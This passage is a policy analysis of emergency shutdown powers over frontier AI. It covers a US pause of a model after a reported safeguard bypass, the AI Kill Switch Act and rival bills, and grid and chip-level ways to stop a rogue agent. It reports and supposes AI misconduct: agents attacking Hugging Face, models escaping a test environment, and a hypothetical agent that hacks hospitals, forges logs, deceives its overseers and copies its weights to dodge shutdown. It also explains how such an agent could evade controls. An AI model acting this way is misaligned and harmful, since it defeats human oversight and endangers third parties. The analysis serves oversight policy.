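Sacks defended the order, arguing that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. He also thought it was inconsistent for a company to warn the world about Mythos and then play down a hole in the safeguards around it. According to Steptoe, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, also agreed with the government and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning."

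The best argument for acting quickly is that a government can reverse a pause but not a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. Officials who had just heard from Amazon could not be sure how much the method could do, and Anthropic had a large financial interest in concluding that it was harmless. That could justify a short pause while someone tested it.

Eighteen days is much harder to justify on the public evidence. Government specialists could have given the tasks in Amazon's report to GPT-5.5 and learned fairly quickly whether Fable 5 added anything. An administration official told Axios that other models were not comparable threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. This is a reason to guard Mythos's abilities closely, but it doesn't show that Amazon's method unlocked them.

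More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the controls, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In a letter led by the security specialist Alex Stamos, they argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The shutdown hurt people who were using the models to find and repair flaws. The R Street Institute objects to the order's aim as well as its procedure, because it thinks export controls cannot work on a cloud service and will push other countries towards American companies' rivals.

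Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statute with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also believed that officials were wrong about Fable 5. Its complaint about the process is stronger, because it holds even if the NSA has evidence that nobody else has seen. Officials could have shown that evidence to Anthropic's cleared staff or to a judge in private. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before Congress, would write a procedure for such orders into law. Kessler, however, told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", and that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

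Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might also make developers less open with officials about their models. Anyone who finds a jailbreak in another company's model may be reluctant to report it too, since Amazon's own engineers lost access to Fable 5 after their chief executive reported one. A less scrupulous company could instead use such a report to get a competitor's product taken off the market.

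By September relations had improved. "We trust Anthropic," Lutnick told Axios (*Lutnick*, 2026), explaining that the company had "done what we asked". Under his June letter, he could still bring back the licence requirement.

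## The AI Kill Switch Act

The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with a rule written for exports. According to Small Wars Journal's summary of Rozenshtein's article, the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. On 23 July 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 returned, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced a bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power designed for AI.

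OpenAI had admitted two days earlier that its agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, the sponsors claimed that their bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". The bill's wording makes that doubtful for both incidents.

### Companies and systems covered

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The secretary of homeland security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure.

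A *covered technology* is an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, as determined by the secretary. If one AI chip costs $2 an hour to rent, a developer would reach the threshold at 50 million chip-hours, or about 83 days on 25,000 chips. If the price fell to $1, the developer could use twice as much computing power before the law applied. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by counting arithmetic operations.

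A *covered entity* is a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
- It offers the technology to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Purely personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. A bank is unlikely to earn $500 million from a Claude-based chatbot, but a cloud company might earn that much by selling access to Claude.

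It is unclear how the revenue condition applies to new models, which have no revenue from the previous year. If the conditions apply to each model separately, Anthropic would have had no duties for Fable 5 at its release in June. Under a second possible reading, a company that qualifies through one established product has duties for all its large systems. The clause on shutdown capability refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which fits the second reading better, but a company could argue for the first. The secretary could settle the question, because the bill requires CISA to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

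Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to his office. He did not rule out adding them to an alert system later. A developer that only publishes weights has no hosted service to switch off. When updating the definitions, the secretary would have to consider how developers make weights available.

### What companies would have to be able to do

CISA would also have 90 days to write rules that require each covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

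- stop the model from producing answers;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the secretary identifies as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The sponsors also promise that developers would have to be able to throttle their systems. The bill only requires the secretary to *consider* mandating this, along with the ability to disable one capability or move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. These narrower steps would disrupt a bank that relies on the system the least. If the rules leave them out, officials may later find that the company can carry out only broader ones.

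CISA would also publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system, but not until 180 days after enactment. Companies could therefore face a binding duty three months before they see the agency's advice on how to meet it.

A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, the same as in California and much longer than New York's 72 hours. If that deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, it would have run out on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to Homeland Security, and the bill does not require anyone to warn the victim of an attack.

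### The four covered incidents

Outside testing, any of the following would be a *covered incident*:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
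4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Examples of the fourth include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights.

Only the second kind requires any harm, so Homeland Security could issue an order if a public chatbot hid one trivial action from a monitor. The main limit is that the response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

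The power is much weaker against a danger that someone discovers in advance, because the secretary must first determine that an incident "has occurred". In the Fable 5 case, Amazon's researchers had found a way past the safeguards, but nobody had reported deaths or large losses. An official might argue that the model pursued a goal Anthropic did not intend. Anthropic could reply that the model was doing what the researchers asked it to do in a test. The Commerce Department would probably have had to use its export rule again.

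Other bills focus more on prevention. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Acting earlier could prevent more harm, but officials would have to rely on predictions. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises California's shutdown proposal and the SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined on 19 November, for not specifying what evidence would justify an emergency order.

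### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes an OpenAI statement that the attack "occurred during an internal evaluation". The bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its definition of an incident. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical attack would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

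The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has broken into another company's servers has arguably left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could rely on that phrase.

The exclusion is sensible because developers deliberately provoke deception in the laboratory to learn how to prevent it, and they might do so less often if they had to report every success. Congress could protect that work by excluding tests only while their effects stay inside the test environment, so that an attack on an outsider would be reportable even if it began in a test.

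Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. If the bill's conditions apply to each model separately, that model was not covered, because no third party could use it. If OpenAI's public products bring all its large systems under the bill, the research model might be covered, and so might Anthropic's Model 2. A company that trained a powerful model and sold nothing would not be covered under either reading.

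### What a company could still hide

The bill treats concealment as an incident only when the AI system itself conceals something. If a developer found that its model could plan an attack on a power grid, and its executives decided to tell nobody, the company would have no incident to report. The model would not have hidden anything from a monitor or acted against its instructions.

Homeland Security could subpoena documents and testimony, but officials might have no reason to do so unless an employee or a rival tipped them off. The bill also does not provide for regular outside audits, which could reveal such a finding.

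If a model deceives its monitors, the company may know no more than the government. The company's 15-day deadline starts only when it becomes aware of the incident, so if its monitoring is poor, months could pass before the 15 days begin.

Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from disclosure under federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws. That is reasonable for an unpatched flaw, but the exemption has no time limit and would still apply after the company fixed the flaw. The secretary would have to report to Congress after issuing an order, but an incident that led to no order could remain known only to the company and the department.

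### An order and its deadlines

Suppose that at noon on 1 March 2027, Homeland Security determines that a widely used model has gained unauthorised access to its own weights. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary orders the developer to stop the model from producing answers.

| Time | What happens under the bill |
|---|---|
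| 1 March, noon | The order takes effect, and the developer must carry out its duties "as soon as practicable" |
| 3 March, noon | The 48 hours for asking the secretary to reconsider run out |
| 8 March, noon | If the developer petitioned at the last moment and has heard nothing, the silence counts as a refusal |
| 11 March, noon | After ten days of defiance, the maximum penalty reaches $200 million |
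| 30 April | The 60 days for asking the D.C. Circuit to review the order run out |

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that Homeland Security would get no direct access to the developer's servers. The company would carry out the order, preserve the weights and the records of what the system did, tell operators and users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then have to verify compliance through an audit, system data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Preserving the weights would let investigators run the model again, which METR could not do after the Hugging Face attack, but it would also mean keeping a dangerous model that someone might steal.

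The petition would not suspend the order. The developer could go to the D.C. Circuit without waiting for the secretary's answer, and that court could presumably suspend the order while it considered the case. The court refused to do that for Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute. Customers who depended on the model would have no right under the bill to petition or seek review.

On this timetable, Anthropic would have had an answer about Fable 5 within seven days, with silence counting as a refusal. That is better than 18 days of negotiation with no deadline. But the secretary would not have to show the developer any evidence beforehand or give reasons for refusing a petition. The bill also sets no end date for an order or test for lifting it, whereas California's proposal would require officials to withdraw an order once the danger had passed.

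### How much the penalties would hurt

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The secretary could impose a penalty only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and would have to consider factors such as the company's good faith.

Companies of different sizes would feel the higher penalty very differently:

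| Developer's annual revenue | Average revenue per day | Ten days at $20 million, in days of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 146 |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 10 |
| $40 billion | $110 million | 1.8 |

If an order stopped all of a developer's business, a developer with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue would take in more each day by disobeying than it could owe in penalties. Most orders would affect only one model, so the incentive to disobey would usually be smaller. A company that disobeyed would also risk its reputation and government contracts. The attorney general could ask a federal district court to enforce the law, and defying a judge could have much more serious consequences than the daily penalty.

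The bill has a generous exception for technical failures. A company that fails to comply because of a "technical defect" is not in violation if it corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a faulty reporting form. As written, it could also excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency, as long as the company repaired it within those 30 days. Congress could fix this by limiting the exception to failures that happen when no order is in force.

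### Two other bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act in September. Anyone selling an advanced model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, but the developer would decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* describes a switch that could slow down an agent as well as halt it. Kennedy's worst case was a model that improved itself until nobody could control it.

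On 16 September he asked for unanimous consent, a way of speeding a bill through the Senate that any one member can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. This is a fair objection to a broad mandate, and the House bill's $100 million and $500 million thresholds partly address it. But a medical program could still stop working if the large model behind it went offline.

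Paul suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay. In WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Kennedy admits that his own party had "no appetite" to act. Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reports that there was no timetable for a vote even before Paul objected.

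Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards to help organisations find every AI agent on their networks, verify who built it and who runs it, monitor it and revoke its access. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and deploy agents. Other organisations would receive guidance.

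A network owner can revoke an agent's access without the developer's cooperation or a federal order, but this protects only the owner's systems, and the agent can keep operating elsewhere. Identity checks would also work better on well-behaved agents than on one trying to hide. Supporters of the bill include GoDaddy and Infoblox, which deal in internet names and addresses and could benefit if the standards use that infrastructure to identify agents.

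### Who should hold the switch?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have not settled who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off or when it would be justified. The Lieu–Moran bill is fairly clear on the first question, since Homeland Security gives the order and the company carries it out. When a shutdown would be justified depends on the bill's definitions, which could include a harmless lie to a monitor and leave out an attack that began as a test.

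The best reason to leave the decision to companies is that they know their systems. A developer can tighten a classifier or suspend one user while an official is still trying to establish what happened. Leaving the decision to companies also keeps a government from using that power against a company it may dislike. But a developer loses revenue when it stops a model, and other people may bear the harm if it doesn't. In late May, OpenAI saw models escape their test environment and let the evaluation continue. Kennedy's bill would have required OpenAI to have a switch but let the company decide whether to use it.

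A government can consider harm to people outside the company, and can order the company to act when the company would rather wait. The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The poll is evidence that voters want a switch to exist, but not that they want Homeland Security to control it.

Officials could also abuse the power. One of the bill's examples of lost control is a system that disobeys its developer or operator in a high-stakes setting. If a military unit were the operator and Claude refused a request because Anthropic had trained it to, a hostile official could call the refusal a covered incident and order Anthropic to shut the model down. Anthropic would have a good defense, because it intended the refusal, but it might have to make that defense in court while the model was offline. The concern is realistic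 because Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

Some opponents think a required switch would itself be dangerous. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the switch to an encryption chip the US government promoted in the 1990s, which let officials with the right keys decode private communications. The comparison is only partly apt because the bill gives officials no key to a company's servers. Still, an intruder or a disgruntled employee could misuse a mechanism that stops a model everywhere at once. Companies that run their own servers already have some means of stopping a model this way, so the law would need to make them protect that mechanism as carefully as the model's weights.

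The *Washington Examiner* headline *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) puts the objection more strongly. A sudden shutdown could do harm if hospitals or power companies relied on the model. The secretary would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the clause on emergency orders requires only a proportionate response. It would be safer to make officials consider disruption again before each order, and to make companies test their backups in advance.

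A shutdown could also fail to stop the agent. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that the harness, the software that directs an agent, can switch to another company's model when the first goes offline. The harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and run on several computers at once. Under the Lieu–Moran bill, an order goes to the company responsible for the covered technology. Officials might need further orders for other developers, and the bill gives them no clear power over a harness on a third party's computer.

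Sharing control would reduce some of these risks. The company could keep the technical switch, an independent evaluator could check the evidence, and officials could issue an order that expired after a few days unless a judge extended it. It would still take effect at once, but a mistaken or vindictive order would not last indefinitely. Senate negotiators discussed a role for federal courts when the government wants to block an unsafe model's release, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The same part of the proposal would have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

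### The administration's opposition and the bills' prospects

President Trump said on 14 September that existing authorities already gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. He was talking about AI rules in general, but the remark suggested he would not sign a new law. The Fable 5 order shows that the executive branch can act under existing law, but it is weaker evidence that those tools are adequate, because its legal basis was doubtful and it gave Anthropic no clear way to appeal.

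The administration has also played down talk abroad that it holds an AI kill switch, according to The Logic's *U.S. Congress members propose an AI kill switch*. An explicit shutdown power would make such talk harder to play down and might push foreign customers towards other suppliers. Technology companies also argue that forcing American developers to slow down would help Chinese ones, who wouldn't stop. This argument is stronger against a long general pause than against a brief order aimed at one malfunctioning system.

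None of the three bills has become law:

| Bill | Who could stop a system | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | the developer, which must also obey Homeland Security's orders | introduced in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9917, according to the U.S. House of Representatives |
| AI Emergency Button Act | the developer | Paul blocked Kennedy's attempt to fast-track it on 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | the organisation whose network the agent uses | Gottheimer's office announced its introduction on 9 September, though WLRN still listed it as not formally introduced a week later |

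Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill in 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then will lapse unless a member reintroduces it.

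## Stopping a system through electricity and chips

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would go to the company responsible for a model. That company might refuse, or might have no control over the copy doing the damage. Officials would then have to turn to whoever controls the building, the electricity supply or the chips.

In an October 2026 white paper, Colgan and colleagues at Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab concluded that neither federal nor state officials could cut off an AI system's electricity both quickly and lawfully. They don't propose a new law, and they consider only American authority over the sites where models are used. Those sites are smaller and harder to find than training sites, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

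### When a power cut might help

Cutting the power is the last of six steps in the white paper's "escalation ladder", because it is the least precise and most costly:

| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | developer, deployer | the system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | developer, cloud provider | the agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
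| 3. Shut down the model | developer | copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | data-centre operator | the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | network and data-centre companies | one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | utility, grid operator, government | backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

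Colgan and colleagues illustrate the last step with an agent that a mid-sized firm built for commercial cyber operations. The firm licensed a closed model, fine-tuned it and runs it in a colocation data centre, which rents space to many companies. The licence gives the model's developer no control over the finished agent or its hardware. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

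A power cut might help here because the agent runs on identifiable machines and is only moderately dangerous. In a civilisational emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. In a minor incident, the steps above would usually be enough. For instance, OpenAI itself deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

The scenario requires every earlier step to fail. Colgan and colleagues argue that this is less unlikely than it may look, because a capable system could cause those failures by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it. They concede that a power cut is unlikely to work on an agent that can move to other computers faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

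### One order, from the agent to the generators

Suppose a hospital reports this agent and officials decide to cut its power. The white paper lists five reasons such an order could fail, including trouble locating the agent, backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty.

Officials first have to find the machines. The hospital's logs show the address the intrusion came from, but it may belong to another victim whose computers the agent is using. The firm that deployed the agent knows where it rents space, and its bills would show the location even if its logs were false. The model's developer knows which firms hold a licence. If the developer won't name them, officials may have to trace connections back through one network company after another, or wait for an answer to a subpoena.

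With an address, they can fairly easily identify the data centre's operator and the local utility, even if the developer doesn't cooperate. The utility knows which lines feed the building but not what each tenant's computers are doing. The operator knows which racks the developer rents and which other tenants would lose power, possibly including a supplier to the same hospital.

Next, officials need legal authority, which Colgan and colleagues think they would realistically have to get through the courts if the companies won't act voluntarily. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing from the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. In 2011 the Justice Department used one against Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers. Officials replaced the criminals' control servers with their own and sent the malicious program a command to stop. The false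 consulting fees might support a similar case, because federal law lets prosecutors ask a court to halt a fraud.

Prosecutors prepared the Coreflood case before going to court, but here they might have only hours to persuade a judge that nobody controlled the agent. The developer's test records would be some of the best evidence that the model could behave this way. Without them, the judge would have to rely on victims' accounts and whatever the deployer could reconstruct from unreliable logs. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) reports the white paper's warning that the agent might copy itself before officials obtained and carried out a court order.

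The utility can cut the grid supply without any information from the developer, but it needs to know that the order is lawful. According to Heatmap, the rules for the power grid don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency of this kind. The people who wrote them did not expect that activity inside one building might endanger people thousands of miles away. A utility that cut off a customer on an official's informal request might have to defend that decision in court.

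When a data centre loses grid power, its batteries usually last long enough for diesel generators to take over. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which this equipment kept data centres running. *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, alchristie's full or partial repost of a Wall Street Journal report, describes two events in Virginia that fit that description. About 70 data centres disconnected from the grid in July 2024 when a high-voltage line failed, and about 40 did so in February 2025 after another line malfunctioned. Their equipment had detected the disturbance and automatically switched to backup power.

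The data-centre operator controls the generators and knows how much fuel is on site. If there is enough for 48 hours, the agent might keep running for that long after a power cut, or longer if more fuel arrives. An operator willing to turn off the generators could have switched off just the agent's racks and spared the other tenants. An operator that refuses can keep the generators running until officials enter the site or block its fuel. Cutting the grid supply therefore adds little in either case, which supports the white paper's description of it as "at best a weak backstop".

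Some sites will have no grid supply to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites reports that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt data centre in West Texas that would run on gas without a grid connection. Thirty miles away, Microsoft and Chevron are developing another of about 2 gigawatts. To cut power to such sites, officials would have to shut down the generators or stop their gas supply.

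Finally, someone has to confirm that no copy is running elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. An agent with access to the weights could send them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes, and a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has enough memory to hold them. The developer knows the model's size and hardware needs, which would help officials decide where to look. If it withholds that information, they have to search more widely.

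Even with full cooperation, officials could not prove that no copy existed. Cloud companies could check for new accounts in the deployer's name, and victims could watch for the agent's known credentials. If the attacks stopped, the agent might have stopped running, or it might be idle on a machine nobody had checked.

### Federal emergency powers over electricity

The federal government has an emergency power over electricity, but Congress designed it to maintain supply. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary compel companies to generate electricity or connect their facilities to each other. The Energy Department's regulations define an emergency as an unexpected shortage of electricity, which doesn't cover an AI agent attacking hospitals from a well-supplied data centre.

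The Trump administration has used this power broadly. The president directed the department to use authority meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants (Klass and Owen, *The President and the Power Grid*, 2026). The department has issued more than 40 such orders and extensions since May 2025. But the D.C. Circuit struck down an order that kept a Michigan coal plant open, holding that section 202(c) is a narrow, last-resort power for immediate threats to the grid's reliability. The ruling could expose the other orders to challenge (Benesch, *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant*, 2026).

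In a crisis, a president might still order a disconnection without first settling whether it was legal. The coal orders suggest that such an order could have practical effects long before a court ruled on it. But the utility might want legal certainty before cutting off a customer, and a quick order would not provide it.

US officials have recently directed data centres off the grid to protect the electricity supply. In a July 2026 heatwave, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents had more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An October order meant to prevent blackouts allowed large customers to be moved to backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). These orders show that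 officials can direct data centres' power use in an emergency, but in both cases the computers were expected to keep running.

Disconnecting many sites at once is dangerous because electricity supply and demand have to stay in balance, and a sudden fall in demand can force power plants to shut down. In each of the Virginia events, demand fell by less than 2,000 megawatts, and the grid operator, PJM, reduced supply in time. PJM's Mike Bryson worried about a drop of 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the grid's reliability, issued a serious warning about data centres that suddenly stop drawing power. Disconnecting one ordinary data centre would add little to this risk, but if an agent had spread to dozens of large sites, officials would have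 to coordinate the cuts with the grid operator or risk blacking out the surrounding area.

Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. A British amendment of May 2026 partly addresses this gap. It would let a minister order data centres to shut down, and it would require drills. An order could cover the generators as well as the grid supply, and a drill might reveal that nobody answers the emergency telephone number or that servers restart automatically. The amendment would do less to help officials find an AI agent, and a British minister could not give the same order to a data centre abroad.

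### Controls inside the chip

A chip that could stop itself would avoid the problem of backup power. Researchers have proposed several such controls, mostly to enforce export rules or international agreements, but some could also help in an emergency.

A *location check* estimates where a chip is from how quickly it answers a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server receives an answer after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so a computer nearer the server cannot answer in its place unless someone has extracted the key. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer because the signal cannot be sped up.

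A location check could narrow the search for an agent's hardware, provided officials already knew which chips the agent was using. It does not show what a chip is computing.

An *expiring licence* would let a chip run for a limited time or number of operations. Before it ran out, the issuer would send a new one with a digital signature that the chip could verify. A chip without a valid licence would slow down or stop. This has an advantage over a remote switch when the system is trying to avoid shutdown, because a system that controls the network connection can block a command to stop, but blocking a licence renewal would only stop its own chip.

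The length of a licence determines how quickly refusing to renew it can stop a chip. If licences last 30 days and an emergency starts at a random point in that period, refusal would take an average of 15 days to stop the chip. With a one-hour licence the average falls to 30 minutes, but any failure at the issuer lasting more than an hour would stop every chip that depended on it. Hospitals and banks might then lose their AI services because of a fault unrelated to any dangerous model.

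The most ambitious design is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, which James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues set out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). It would add a second processor that monitors how the AI chip is used and enforces agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. An enclosure would protect the chip and the processor from tampering. Others could inspect the design, and the rules could change without a new chip.

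The flexHEG was still a design in 2025, and what has been built does much less. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips support hardware attestation of their identity and software. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had also built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Even if manufacturers adopted the flexHEG, chips already in data centres would lack the extra processor and the enclosure.

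American legislators have focused on tracking where chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original version would have required location checks on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Sellers would also have had to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The aim was to catch smugglers. Location checks would not by themselves let anyone turn a chip off, but critics fear they would be a first step toward that.

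### Requiring several parties to agree

A single organisation with the power to stop chips could abuse that power or have its key stolen. One remedy is to give keys to several parties and require a minimum number of them to sign each shutdown. These parties might include the manufacturer, the chips' owner and more than one government.

Suppose there are five keyholders and any three can order a shutdown. If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least three is about 0.1%. If each keyholder has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, the chance that fewer than three will answer is about 0.9%. Requiring all five keyholders would make theft less likely to succeed, but an emergency order would then fail about 41% of the time.

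Real keyholders are not independent in this way. The same agent might deceive several of them, and two allied governments might refuse together for political reasons. Keyholders would also need evidence before signing, and the developer might be the only one that had it.

The effect of requiring consent also depends on what the parties must approve. Any one party can block a shutdown that needs everyone's approval, but if renewing a licence needs everyone's approval, any one party can cause a shutdown by doing nothing. Requiring approval for renewals stops a dangerous system more reliably, but it gives each government the power to disable every other government's chips.

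### China's questions to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown technology.

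Nvidia denied the allegation. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no back doors or kill switches and should not have them. He argued that hackers and hostile states could exploit a built-in switch. He did not object to optional software that a chip's owner controls, such as a tool for monitoring the owner's machines.

China had an obvious interest in promoting its own chipmakers, so the accusation is weak evidence about the H20, but the worry behind it is reasonable. If American officials could stop chips in a Chinese data centre, they could do so in a trade dispute as easily as in an AI emergency. European politicians reacted similarly when an American order cut off their countries' users from Claude Fable 5. Buyers who fear such a switch may choose another supplier, so the switch would control fewer of the chips that matter.

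A foreign buyer cannot rely on Nvidia's denial alone and would have to examine the chip's design, then check that the factory had followed it. An open design like the flexHEG would be easier to examine. To check the factory's work, the buyer could take apart a random sample of chips, although a manufacturer might still hide a change in chips outside the sample.

Giving China a veto over shutdowns on its territory would protect it from a shutdown switch controlled by the United States, but American officials could not stop an agent running there without Beijing's agreement. If both countries could veto shutdowns in either country, Beijing could also block one in Virginia. Each country could instead control the chips on its own territory, with joint approval required only for changes to shared rules. Both would find that easier to accept, but an agent could keep running in whichever country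 was slower to act.

Reber instead prefers software under the owner's control, which avoids giving a foreign state an off switch. It would help an owner who wants to stop a runaway agent and can still reach the controls, but officials could not use it to stop a system whose owner refuses to shut it down.
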